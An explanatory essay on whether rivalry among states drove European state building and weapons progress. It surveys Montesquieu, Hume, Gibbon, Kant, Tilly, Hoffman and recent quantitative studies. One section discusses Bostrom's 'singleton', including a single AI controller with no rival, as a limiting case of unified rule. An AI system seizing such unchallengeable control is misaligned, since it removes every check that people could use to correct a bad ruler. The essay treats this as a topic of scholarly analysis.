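# War as the Price of Competition Among States, and Whether a Single AI Controller Should End Both

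## What is the trade-off between peace and competition among states?

Neighboring states with no common ruler can try different laws, taxes and machines and see how the others fare, but they also go to war with one another. A single government over the same territory can stop most of the fighting between its parts, but it may also stop the experiments. Philosophers, and later historians and economists, have argued since the eighteenth century about how far a region can have the experiments without the wars. They most often cite the contrast between Europe and China.

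A polity is any self-governing political unit, from a city-state to an empire. After Rome fell, Europe became a fragmented state system, with many independent polities and none that ruled the whole region. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2014), the economists Ko, Koyama and Sng put the number of European polities at 37 in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. Over the same centuries China was often a unified empire, meaning that one polity ruled most of the region and had no equal nearby. The land between the Mongol steppe and the South China Sea had a single ruler for 1,007 of the years between AD 1 and 1800. China also had the world's largest economy for most of the preindustrial period. Yet sustained economic growth began in western Europe, which had many governments and frequent wars.

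The contrast between a unified China and a divided Europe is less sharp than it first looks. Those 1,007 years of unity make up only 56 percent of the span, and the share falls below half if one starts in 221 BC, ends in 1911 and treats vassal states as independent. Europe also had dozens of polities for more than a thousand years before it industrialized, so fragmentation can have been at most one cause. Ko and colleagues credit unity with sparing China wasteful rivalry, keeping taxes low and letting the population grow faster in peacetime. In their model, the disadvantage of unity was that when steppe invaders broke through, there was no second state to carry on. On this account, Europe's advantage was mainly resilience, and rivalry spurred invention much less than older writers thought.

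### The argument before 1900

The French jurist Montesquieu gave the older view its best-known form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought Asia's wide plains suited great empires, which had to be despotic or they would break apart. Europe's terrain formed many nations of moderate size, and a European state had to govern by laws or it would decay and "become a prey to its neighbours". In this account, the threat of conquest pushes states to govern well. Montesquieu also counted thirteen conquests of Asia, against four great upheavals in Europe since the Greek and Phoenician colonies.

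Much of the rest of Montesquieu's case rested on climate, with cold making people brave and heat making them servile, a theory that is not a sound basis for argument today. Céline Spector, a scholar of Montesquieu, asks whether his contrast between Europe and Asia is an "orientalism" that invents a mythic Asia to flatter Europe. Another entry in the Dictionnaire Montesquieu criticises him for forcing very different societies into rigid schemas. His point about neighbours can stand without the climate theory, but his account of Asia is poor evidence for it.

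Six years before Montesquieu, the Scottish philosopher David Hume made an argument for competition among states that hardly depends on war. In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, he argued that "politeness and learning" grew best where several independent states lay close together and traded with one another. One reason was emulation, the wish to match or outdo a neighbor, but Hume put more weight on the way small territories limit power. In a small state, everyone soon hears of an act of oppression, and the anger spreads. In a large one, the oppression falls on some distant part, and each province is afraid to act first because it doesn't know what the others intend.

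Borders also limit the authority of famous thinkers. The French eagerly adopted Descartes's philosophy, but other nations soon found its weak sides, and Newton's theory met its severest scrutiny abroad. Hume believed that in China, a single empire with one language and one law, the authority of Confucius had reached every corner and nobody dared dispute it. He made a similar point about manufactures in *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, arguing that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them. But he warned that so few people pursue the sciences in any country that chance must greatly influence where the sciences flourish. That warning applies with some force to an argument based on Greece, modern Europe and China.

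The historian Edward Gibbon also argued, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, that dividing Europe among many states reduced the risk from bad rulers. Under Rome, the happiness of a hundred million people depended on the merit of one or two men, who might be children. Gibbon's Europe had twelve kingdoms, three commonwealths and many smaller states, so when one ruler was a fool, another was likely to be capable. He thought the "mutual influence of fear and shame" restrained tyrants, and that rivalry among so many states sped up the progress of knowledge and industry. If barbarians overran the whole continent, he wrote, ships would carry what remained of its society to America.

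Gibbon was this cheerful because he thought that competition among Europe's states did little harm. He wrote that their armies got their exercise from "temperate and undecisive contests". His memoirs date the essay to before 1774, while a rival view, which Ghosh (2012) examines in *Gibbon Observed*, puts it in early 1780. Either way, he was writing before the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, which were neither temperate nor undecisive. He also saw benefits in unified rule. Elsewhere in his history he named the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus, AD 96 to 180, as the period when the human race was happiest and most prosperous. Good emperors ruled a unified empire in those years, but Gibbon complained that nothing guaranteed that the next emperor would be good.

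Immanuel Kant described the trade-off in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He held that people develop their talents through "unsocial sociability": they need one another's company but cannot stop competing within it. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each must reach past the others for light. Without rivalry, he thought, people would have lived as shepherds in perfect concord, and their talents would have stayed undeveloped. Montaigne had noticed the same pairing of sociability and rivalry two centuries earlier, in a line that heads *Good out of evil* (2009), a book chapter on Kant's idea.

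Kant saw the same pressure among states, since none could neglect its culture without losing power to the others. But he rejected Gibbon's view of war. He thought that devastation and constant preparation for war stunted human development, and he expected exhaustion to drive states into a league under common laws. Even under such a league, he worried that "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep".

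In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rejected a single world ruler as the solution to war. He argued that laws lose force as a government's reach grows, so a universal monarchy becomes "a soulless despotism" and finally falls into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even with the constant danger of war, and wanted a federation to keep the peace among them while they continued to compete. His claim about anarchy is empirical, and if it is true, the records of large empires should show civil wars.

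### Conquest, exit and imitation

Competitive discovery means finding better institutions or technologies because separate polities try different things and people can compare, copy or reward the results. Montesquieu, Hume and Gibbon each described a different mechanism for this, and some depend on war more than others.

Selection by conquest is the replacement of weaker polities by stronger ones through war. Montesquieu described this mechanism, and Charles Tilly's bellicist theory, which holds that preparing for and fighting wars built the modern state, is a modern relative. Selection by conquest requires war, or at least a threat of war that rulers believe. It rewards military strength, which may come from sound taxation and honest officials but may also come from horses. Of the ten dynasties that ruled a unified China after 221 BC, Ko and colleagues count three that fell to nomadic invaders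 and two that nomadic conquerors founded. Steppe armies often had the upper hand because they could move fast over long distances, and that ability is a poor predictor of how well anyone will govern farmers.

Exit happens when people or capital leave one polity for another that treats them better. Gibbon described life without it in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). The empire took in so much of the world that a man who had displeased the emperor had nowhere to run: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." In divided Europe he could cross a border, find a refuge and perhaps make a new fortune. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ko and colleagues quote, lists Paracelsus, Comenius, Descartes, Hobbes and Bayle among the thinkers who survived by moving between states. Exit requires a border and a willing host, but no battle. But exit favors people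 who can move. A scholar with a patron abroad could leave much more easily than a peasant who depended on his land, so rulers had reason to court the scholar and could go on exploiting the peasant.

Imitation is one state copying what has worked in another. In Hume's examples, the English learned from the decency of the French stage, and the French were beginning to admire a more robust foreign taste. States can imitate each other only if they differ and have enough contact to notice the differences. Imitation works in peacetime, probably better than in wartime, because war reduces contact.

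In principle, only selection by conquest needs war, but the threat of war may also be what motivates rulers to court talent and copy good ideas. A prince who drives out his best weavers loses their taxes, and his neighbor may spend the gain on soldiers. Kant's remark that states cultivate learning to keep their power implies much the same thing. Gibbon's phrase about fear and shame joins two motives that a test would have to separate, because much of the fear comes from armies, while a ruler can feel shame before his equals without them. If rulers courted talent and copied good ideas mainly because they feared invasion, lasting peace would weaken exit and imitation too. If profit, prestige and curiosity were enough, peace would do little to slow discovery. Hume's best cases favor the second possibility, since the foreigners who criticized Descartes were not doing so for fear of the French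 army. But those cases concern scholars, and tax systems may be different.

### Which violence an empire removes

Interstate war is organized fighting between independent polities. People also die in civil wars over who will rule a single polity, in rebellions against its government, and when governments kill their own subjects. Unification can end interstate war inside the new borders without ending these other kinds of killing. Gibbon reports that after the Roman emperor Caracalla had his brother and co-ruler Geta murdered, more than twenty thousand people were killed as supposed friends of Geta, though ancient figures of this kind are rough. An empire can also still fight interstate wars on its frontiers. Gibbon puts Roman losses in the invasion of Caledonia, in northern Britain, a few years earlier at more than fifty thousand.

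Unification also changes how wars are classified. If an empire absorbs two kingdoms, a later battle between their armies counts as civil war, so the number of interstate wars is lower even if just as many people die. A fair comparison between a fragmented region and a unified one must therefore count deaths from all organized violence, in proportion to population, over a period long enough to include an empire's collapse as well as its good years.

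### A ruler with no rivals at all

Rome and dynastic China always had neighbors who could invade them. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for the limiting case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

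A single AI controller is one form of singleton: one AI system, or one group commanding it, that no rival can challenge. Bostrom weighs arguments for and against a singleton, and one of those against it closely resembles the eighteenth-century case. He notes that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology and examples may spread there and prompt reform. None of these remedies can rescue people from a bad singleton.

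### Four quantities

Weighing peace against competition requires four estimates. Let G be the gains from competition, counting only discovery beyond what a single government would have achieved. Let s be the share of G that depended on war, from 0 to 1. Let L be the losses from interstate war and from arming for it, and U the losses under unified rule, including rebellion, civil war, official killing and misrule unchecked by rivals. Relative to a region at peace under one government with no such losses, warring states are worth G − L, a unified empire is worth −U, and states that compete but never fight would be worth (1 − s)G.

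On this accounting, unity beats warring states only when L is greater than G + U. Competition without war beats competition with it whenever L is greater than sG, which is a much easier condition to meet if s is small. If s is close to 1, peace eliminates nearly all of the extra discovery, whoever keeps the peace. The formula makes peaceful competition look better than it is, because it assumes that states can stay at peace without heavy arming. Kant doubted that they could for long, and thought that the expense of standing armies eventually made peace more oppressive than a short war. For a single AI controller, U is the hardest quantity to estimate, because every ruler in history has had rivals somewhere.

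The four quantities are also hard to express in a common unit. L consists largely of deaths, while much of G is income and knowledge that arrived generations later, after most of the people who suffered in the wars had died. Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. Subtracting L from G assumes that the later gains can make up for the earlier deaths.

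## Did war build the European states?

Modern governments have permanent tax offices, salaried officials and standing armies. Around 1500, European rulers had limited powers to tax and no professional bureaucracy, and they relied largely on hired soldiers. The American sociologist Charles Tilly attributed the change to war in his bellicist theory, which he summed up in 1975 in a sentence that scholars still debate: "War made the state, and the state made war." If he was right, the modern state, the best-known institution to come out of Europe's rivalry, depended on Europe's wars, and s, the share of competition's gains that depended on war, may be large.

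### How fighting led to taxing

Tilly explained the mechanism in a 1985 essay and developed it at length in his 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. He divided state agents' uses of organized violence into four activities. War making is eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the territory a ruler controls. State making is doing the same to rivals inside it. Protection is acting against the enemies of the ruler's clients, who were at first mainly landlords, churchmen and the ruler's own armed retainers. Extraction is obtaining the means for the other three activities, by anything from plunder to regular taxation.

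In Tilly's idealized sequence, a great lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. His army needs men, food, lodging and money, so he takes them from the people who live there. Local magnates with their own castles and armed men stand in his way, so he has to buy them off, disarm them or destroy them. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began pulling down the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, but the crown needed another half century to establish an effective monopoly of force. The ruler also needs tax collectors, account keepers, courts and police. These stay in place when the war ends and make the next war easier to pay for.

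The process sped up as war became more expensive. Gennaioli and Voth (2015) recount in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* that cannon could destroy walls within hours that had withstood year-long sieges. Italian engineers responded with brick-covered earthen bulwarks, which resisted cannon fire but were very expensive. Rulers also began to garrison and drill their soldiers all year round. Historians call these changes the military revolution. Austria's army grew from about 9,000 soldiers in 1550 to 253,000 in 1780.

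Rulers borrowed to pay for war. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent interest. By the death of Louis XIV in 1715, the crown owed about 3 billion francs, roughly eighteen years of its revenue. A ruler who wanted to keep borrowing needed regular taxes and had a lasting interest in helping merchants grow rich. Taxes rarely fell back to their old level after a war. In Britain they rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

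People resisted paying. Where resistance was vigorous, Tilly argued, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do afterwards. War also changed who did the governing. Before the French Revolution every European government practiced indirect rule, governing through local notables such as English justices of the peace or Prussian landowners known as junkers. These men had wide discretion and might side with a rebellion. Governments gradually moved to direct rule, mostly after 1789, with officials in each locality and police who answered to the state.

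In Tilly's account, rulers wanted to beat their competitors, and national states were an unplanned by-product. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for protection from it, and he thought governments often fit the definition because they provoked or invented many of the wars from which they shielded their subjects. He borrowed an example from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose, the extra 25 million is tribute. Tilly offered the comparison with racketeering as an analogy and admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

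Tilly's 1990 book explains why states that faced similar wars developed differently. On the coercion-intensive path, rulers with few cities and little commerce took men and supplies directly from the countryside, which required a large administration. Prussia militarized much of German social life in trying to match the armies of much larger neighbors. On the capital-intensive path, city-states such as Venice and Genoa relied on merchants' money. On the mixed path, which Tilly called capitalized coercion, rulers such as the kings of England and France brought cities and their capital inside a territorial state. He expected the mixed form to win once war cost more than a single city could afford, and he estimated that Europe went from about two hundred states in 1500 to as few as twenty-five after the First World War.

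### Matching wars to borders

Tilly's counts were rough. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, tested the territorial part of his theory by matching 346 interstate wars to maps of Europe's borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790. They counted a gain in land as war-related only if it came during or just after a war in which the gaining and losing states fought on opposite sides. Land that a weak ruler gave up under threat counts as a peaceful transfer, so the method probably understates what armies achieved.

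They measured how concentrated the territory was with an index that economists also use for market shares. If polity i holds a share aᵢ of the whole area, the concentration C is

C = Σ aᵢ²

C is the probability that two points picked at random lie in the same polity. It is 1 under a single empire and close to 0 when every locality governs itself. In Europe it rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, so most of the consolidation came from large states growing.

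War accounts for much of that growth, but by no means all. Russia and Prussia took most of their new land in wars. The Habsburgs gained a great deal through marriage early on, then conquered large areas from the Ottomans. Between 1490 and the Revolution, France gained somewhat more territory peacefully than by fighting, though one might expect it to be a model of Tilly's theory.

Cederman and colleagues ran regressions on all the states, including the ones that disappeared. Larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and their advantage was much greater in wartime. States that had already conquered territory also gained more in later wars, as Tilly's idea of a self-reinforcing process implies. But when the researchers added country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times, this second estimate shrank until they couldn't distinguish it from zero. Perhaps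 some countries were good at conquest throughout, and earlier conquests did little to make them better at it.

The evidence on losses is also weak at this level. Small states did not lose more land in wartime than large ones, partly because only large states have much land to lose. Past defeats barely predicted further losses.

The results are firmer when the unit of analysis is a pair of states, which gives more than three million observations. Within a pair, war combined with an advantage in size predicted gains at the other state's expense. Past conquests predicted new ones even after the researchers controlled for the pair's fixed characteristics. In this analysis, states that had lost land in earlier wars did lose more in later ones. Peace treaties recorded a large majority of the war-related gains, which makes it less likely that the researchers confused cause and effect. They concede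 that no statistical method could isolate the effect of war on the whole three-century process, because strong states chose to fight and fighting made some of them stronger.

The pattern did not last. Concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, then fell as empires broke up. After the collapse of the Soviet Union it was 0.17, about the same as in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism and norms against conquest, which play little part in Tilly's account of borders.

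### Why so many small states survived

Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) uses the same map data and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Abramson finds that the typical European state shrank over the centuries when war was supposed to be selecting for size, by one measure from about 8,400 square kilometers in 1100 to under 600 in 1790. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth, and the military revolution did not visibly change this.

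The two findings are compatible because they describe different things. Suppose that one kingdom holds half of a region and a hundred equal lordships share the rest. C is about 0.25, and the typical polity has half a percent of the land. If the kingdom expands to 70 percent and all the lordships survive with equal shares of the rest, C rises to 0.49 while the typical polity shrinks to 0.3 percent. A randomly chosen village is then more likely to have a powerful king, although most rulers are still petty lords.

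Cederman and colleagues also partly explain which states survived. Many states ended through dynastic unions in peacetime, when larger states were more likely to vanish, but in wartime small states died far more often. Conquest did select against small states, but it was one of several causes of state death, and a great many tiny polities survived three centuries of nearly constant war.

Abramson argues that before the French Revolution, towns rich from trade could hire soldiers as easily as kings could. Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 percent more revenue than France. He estimates that doubling the urban population of a 100-by-100-kilometer area added between 0.4 and 0.9 of a state to it. To separate cause from effect, he used long-run shifts in temperature that made land better or worse for growing wheat. He assumes these shifts changed the size of towns without directly changing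 how many states formed. That assumption is open to question because grain feeds armies as well as towns, but he calculates that a moderate direct effect would not overturn the result.

In Europe's commercial belt, from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, trade therefore helped many polities survive. The fragmentation was thus partly a product of commerce, which matters for the comparison between peace and competition. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt, whose work Abramson builds on, had already argued that burghers used their wealth to bargain for independence and formed leagues to defend it. Spruyt also thinks Tilly went too far in treating war as both necessary and sufficient for state formation, since weak states often survived through alliances and negotiation. Cederman and colleagues accept this and include such balancing in their version of the theory. Without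 such balancing, the conquerors would have kept growing until one of them ruled everything.

Stable borders may also have served rulers better than their subjects. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) models territorial states as a cartel, in which rulers recognize one another's borders to reduce competition in the "market for governance" and keep tax revenues high. On this view, agreement among rulers can produce separate states, but it also removes some of the pressure on rulers to govern well.

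### Inheritance and the Church

States could also grow through marriage and inheritance. The sociologists Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma attribute the falling number of states to dynastic consolidation. Under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits everything, families stopped dividing their lands among heirs, and marriages joined one inheritance to another. Gorski and Sharma count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610, and they describe kings as patriarchs who cared more about the family line than about territory. Cederman and colleagues reply that growth by marriage was hard to separate from growth by war. Peace treaties often included a marriage, and lands gained by marriage tended to keep their own privileges, so they yielded fewer resources than conquered ones.

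Primogeniture also strengthened states internally. Dincecco (2023), in *New Perspectives on State Formation*, reviews work by Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell on how monarchs passed on power. A king without a clear heir risks a coup, because his supporters do not know whom to back. But an adult heir may grow impatient and organize the coup himself. An eldest son is usually young enough to wait, and everyone knows who he is. A ruler who expects his son to succeed him has more reason to invest in a tax system that will pay off in thirty years.

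The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse gives the Catholic Church the central role in forming European states. In her account, the popes deliberately kept Europe divided to contain the Holy Roman Empire. They also ran the most capable administration of the Middle Ages, and kings copied its methods for collecting taxes, organizing courts and handling petitions. She sees early modern war as a result of this earlier state making. If she is right about the copying, much of the modern state spread by imitation of an organization that was not a rival kingdom. Cederman and colleagues cite comparable work by Huang and Kang, who credit emulation and learning with forming the East Asian state system in the first millennium AD.

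Dincecco admires these books but doesn't think they rule out war as a cause. He argues that Europe might well have stayed divided without papal scheming, since no empire was bound to unite it. He and two colleagues found that medieval polities under greater military pressure were significantly more likely to set up parliaments. Other researchers found that conflict was associated with more representative government and higher fiscal capacity in more than 2,300 towns of the German lands. Dincecco concludes that many causes worked together. That seems right, but it means nobody has a good estimate of how much of the European state would not have developed if Europe's rulers had fought less.

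### Why war strengthened some states and destroyed others

War was common long before 1500, and in most places it did not build strong governments. Even after 1500, its effects varied widely. England's tax revenue per person rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5 by the 1780s, while the Ottoman Empire's slipped from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's total revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780, and its neighbors then divided up the country.

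Gennaioli and Voth explain the difference by how much money mattered for winning. In their model two rulers each decide how far to centralize taxation, which means paying off or fighting local power holders. War moves revenue from the loser to the winner. If the rulers are alike in everything except their revenues R₁ and R₂, the first wins with probability

p = R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

where λ is the sensitivity of victory to money. A ruler with four times his rival's revenue wins half the time if λ is 0, about 59 percent of the time if λ is 0.25, and 80 percent of the time if it is 1.

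When λ is low, war discourages state building. A ruler who pays for a good tax system only makes himself a better target, because a poor neighbor has nearly even odds of taking it. When λ is higher, a ruler whose country is already cohesive gains a lot by investing. One whose country is full of entrenched local powers pays more for every coin he raises, sees that he can't catch up, and stops investing. When λ is very high, every ruler has to invest in the state.

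They tested this on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Until 1650 the richer side won less than half the time (many battles were draws), and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 it won more often than its opponent, and more often still when its revenue advantage was larger. The evidence for a change in 1650 is weaker than this suggests, because only 38 of the battles in their regressions by period fall in the earlier one, and the estimated effect of money rises by a bit less than half after 1650. Luck could still decide a battle. Over the whole period, a typical increase in the revenue advantage raised the richer side's chance of victory from about 55 to 63 percent.

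The evidence fits the predictions about states reasonably well. In a given half century after 1650, tax pressure fell in one in eight of the cohesive states and a third of the divided ones, compared with none and one in eight before 1650. The sample has only 17 states, so a few cases could shift these shares. Because strong states may also choose to fight, Gennaioli and Voth used wars among a country's neighbors in place of its own. Revenue rose with this measure too, which suggests that the threat of war was enough to make rulers collect more. But neighbors' wars predicted a country's own wars only loosely, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

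If this account is right, war built states only under a particular military technology, and mostly those that were already fairly cohesive. Elsewhere the same wars weakened governments.

### Latin America and Africa

Tilly based his theory on western Europe and warned against using it to predict how other regions would develop. The sociologist Miguel Centeno made Latin America the standard counterexample. He argued that its states fought limited wars and paid for them with customs duties and foreign loans, so they never had to build the administration needed to tax incomes at home. Didac Queralt similarly argues that in the nineteenth century, foreign loans let governments fight large wars without becoming stronger.

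Luis Schenoni disagrees in *Bringing War Back In*. He points out that Centeno was comparing Latin America with Europe over two centuries, and accepted that war mattered for differences within the region. Latin America had almost twice as many interstate wars as Europe in the nineteenth century. In Schenoni's evidence, international disputes were associated with inflation, a hidden tax on people at home, but not with more foreign loans or higher customs revenue.

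His main claim is that the outcome of a war matters more than the mobilization for it. Every government preparing for war takes emergency measures to raise soldiers and money. If it wins, the politicians and officers behind those measures become popular and keep building the state, but if it loses, they are discredited and their opponents dismantle what they built. In 1859, Paraguay was politically stable and well known for its schools, while Argentina could not get Buenos Aires to accept its constitution. Paraguay then lost the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870) to Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, in what was arguably the deadliest international war between 1815 and 1914. By the end of the century, Argentina's literacy rate was twice Paraguay's, and the gap has lasted.

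More generally, states that lost wars fell behind the winners in railway mileage and revenue per person for over twenty years, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. West Germany and Japan look like exceptions, but Schenoni answers that the Cold War soon put both on a new front line, with the victor's support. That may be true, but it is easy to find such an explanation for any defeated state that recovers.

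The argument depends on chance playing a large part in who wins. If better-run states usually won, the winners' later success might only show that they were better run. Schenoni cites research that state capacity does not determine the outcome of wars, and Paraguay lost despite being the more capable state. Gennaioli and Voth's evidence from battles supports this only in part, because money did help states win in Europe after 1650, though only modestly.

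Africa has had less intense interstate war than early modern Europe, and several scholars, including the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, connect this with the weakness of many of its states. Herbst stressed that land was plentiful and people were few, so rulers had little to gain from fighting over distant territory. Where wars were common, the results were mixed. The European story can make fiscal strength and domestic peace seem to go together, but Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, whose findings Cederman and colleagues summarize, found that warfare in Africa left "special-interest states" that could raise a lot of revenue but also had a lot of internal conflict.

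### Strong states and the people in them

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its rules. Whether it makes people better off depends on how the government uses it, and early modern governments mostly used it to fight. On average, at least 80 percent of their spending went to the military. Great powers were at war with each other in 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700, and much of the fighting was over princes' glory and personal power. Some economists model war as a common good that ruler and subjects both want to win, but Gennaioli and Voth think this rarely fits the years from 1600 to 1800. When Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740, it more than doubled the taxes there. That counts as a gain in state capacity, but it presumably didn't benefit the Silesians.

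Stronger states brought benefits. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the English nobility, and nobles gradually stopped settling their quarrels by force. A government that could protect its merchants more cheaply than its rivals could gave them an advantage in foreign markets. City growth after a change of ruler comes closer to measuring such gains than tax receipts do. But the benefits went mainly to people in the states that won, and an assessment of them should also count Schenoni's defeated countries and Poland.

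Some writers have nevertheless drawn a policy from the theory. Schenoni says that pieces like one by Herbst from 2004, which seems to suggest the virtues of letting states fight, give the theory a bad name. Even if war did build Europe's states, it doesn't follow that weak states should be left to fight, because nobody knows which of them war would strengthen and which it would ruin. In the earlier accounting, a larger treasury also adds to G only if people eventually live better because of it.

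Tilly himself thought war contributed only indirectly to Europe's courts and assemblies. Rulers needed their subjects' money and men, and made concessions when the subjects resisted. He worried about the new states of the twentieth century because many of them received weapons and military training from foreign powers, which often guaranteed their borders as well. Their armies could therefore grow powerful without making such bargains with the population.

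## Did war between states produce new technology?

European rulers spent most of their revenue on war, and over the centuries their weapons improved. Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies in Asia and the Middle East used them expertly, yet by the eighteenth century Europeans were well ahead. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), traced this lead to the form that military competition took in western Europe. He described it as a tournament, in which rulers spent heavily to win a prize through war and improved their weapons as a by-product. He extended the argument in a 2015 book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*

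### The tournament model

Hoffman's model has two rulers who each decide whether to go to war over a prize worth P. The prize can be land, a trading advantage or glory, which European princes valued highly. A ruler who enters the war pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and the taxes that support it. He then chooses how much effort z to put in, and each unit of effort costs him c. This is a political cost, which is high where nobles or towns resist taxation. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 expects to gain

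P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit costs him as much as it adds to his expected winnings. If Z is the total effort, z₁ + z₂, ruler 1 stops where Pz₂/Z² = c₁ and ruler 2 where Pz₁/Z² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives

Z = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Let ruler 2 be the one with the higher cost. He wins with probability c₁/(c₁ + c₂), and after paying for his effort he expects to gain P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. He fights only if that is not a loss, so both rulers fight when

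P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Otherwise ruler 2 stays at home, and ruler 1 pays b and takes the prize unopposed.

Suppose the prize is 100, each ruler has a fixed cost of 10, and a unit of effort costs each ruler 1. The prize exceeds the threshold of 10 × 2² = 40, so both fight. Each spends 25 on effort and has an even chance of winning. Together they use up 50 in effort and 20 in fixed costs, or 70 of the 100. Each still expects a net gain of 15.

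If the second ruler's subjects resist taxes more strongly and his cost rises to 3, the threshold becomes 10 × 4² = 160. This is more than the prize of 100, so he stays out. If he fought anyway, he would win a quarter of the time, for an average of 25, but spend 28.75, with 18.75 going to effort and 10 to entering. The first ruler gets the whole prize for 10 without a fight, and neither ruler learns anything about guns.

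Hoffman treats each unit of effort as a chance to find an improvement, which other armies can then copy, so the learning depends on total effort. If each unit had a 2 percent chance of producing an improvement, the 50 units in the first war would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one.

The ratio of the two rulers' costs determines whether they fight, and the sum determines how much they learn. Two rulers who each have a cost of 5 are as evenly matched as two who each have a cost of 1, so they also go to war. But their total effort is only 10, and the chance of an improvement drops to 18 percent. The model therefore allows for regions with constant war and little progress.

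The 70 probably understates the population's losses in such a war. Land that passes from one ruler to another adds no new wealth. And c measures only the ruler's cost of effort, while a king who expects to keep his throne even if he loses can be careless with his subjects' money and lives.

### Japan, India and the four conditions

In a review of Hoffman's book, the economic historian Jari Eloranta (2016) lists Hoffman's four conditions for steady progress in gunpowder weapons. Wars must be frequent, and rulers must spend heavily on them. Rulers must also use gunpowder weapons, because armies learn about the weapons they fight with, and must face few obstacles to adopting others' military innovations. Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. Chinese, Ottoman and Russian rulers had to prepare for nomadic horsemen, so much of their military spending taught them little about guns.

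Japan met most of the conditions for a while. Portuguese traders brought muskets there in 1543, when warlords were fighting for control of the country. Japanese smiths were soon making guns in large numbers, and commanders trained their men to fire in volleys. The Tokugawa family defeated its last serious rivals in 1615 and ruled as shoguns until 1868. No lord could raise an army to match theirs, as in the case of the second ruler with the cost of 3. Apart from a large rebellion in the 1630s, Japan had peace for more than two centuries, and it stopped improving its guns. When American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, the shogunate was too weak to refuse.

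Japan is a better test than a comparison between Europe and Asia, because it shows one country before and after unification. But the shoguns also cut off most contact with foreigners in the 1630s, which would have slowed progress in guns even if the wars had continued. The lost progress may not have mattered much to most Japanese people, who lived for generations without a war, until foreign navies became a threat.

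In eighteenth-century India, several powers fought constantly as the Mughal empire weakened. They bought European guns and hired European officers, but few improvements in gunpowder weapons came from India. Hoffman argues that this was because Indian rulers found it very hard to raise resources, like the two rulers with a cost of 5. Frequent war was not enough to produce new weapons, and rulers also needed tax money to develop them.

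Europe's great powers, by contrast, fought one another much less between 1815 and 1914 than before, yet their weapons kept improving. They remained rivals and kept spending on arms, and governments and firms had learned to develop weapons through research away from the battlefield. An arms race could therefore produce much of the progress that had once come from war. In the earlier accounting, the share s of weapons progress that depended on actual fighting was probably high before 1800 and fell after that.

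### How fast weapons improved

Hoffman measured progress partly through prices. If a musket gets cheaper relative to the wages, iron and wood that go into it, gunsmiths must be using less labor or material to make it. From the fourteenth to the eighteenth century, the relative prices of artillery, handguns and gunpowder fell in western Europe. Productivity barely grew in most preindustrial trades, so a steady fall in relative prices over centuries is unusual. The method misses improvements in quality, such as a musket that costs the same but misfires less often.

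Hoffman also estimated how fast French infantry could shoot. In 1600 fewer than half of the foot soldiers carried guns, which often misfired, and the rest carried pikes. By 1750 every infantryman had a flintlock with a bayonet, a metal ramrod and paper cartridges. His figures imply that successful shots per infantryman rose about tenfold, from one every five minutes to two a minute. That is 1.5 percent a year for 150 years, a respectable rate for labor productivity growth in a modern economy. However, this measures shots rather than victories, and France's enemies were making the same changes.

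Eloranta finds the evidence on military productivity persuasive, but thinks Hoffman plays down how states paid for their wars. The Dutch and British could borrow cheaply from their own merchants, a huge advantage when wars became very large at the end of the eighteenth century. Eloranta also thinks natural resources such as coal did more to determine who won than Hoffman's model implies.

The historian Elizabeth Heath (2018) is much less convinced by Hoffman's model, which she says treats rulers as weighing costs and benefits in much the same way in every century. Hoffman does give culture a role, but he defines it as beliefs that people pick up by imitation, and she argues that this explains continuity better than change. She also faults him for skipping long periods in which European trade turned into conquest, and for neglecting how conquered peoples affected the outcome. Her objections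 apply more to his account of empire than to his account of guns.

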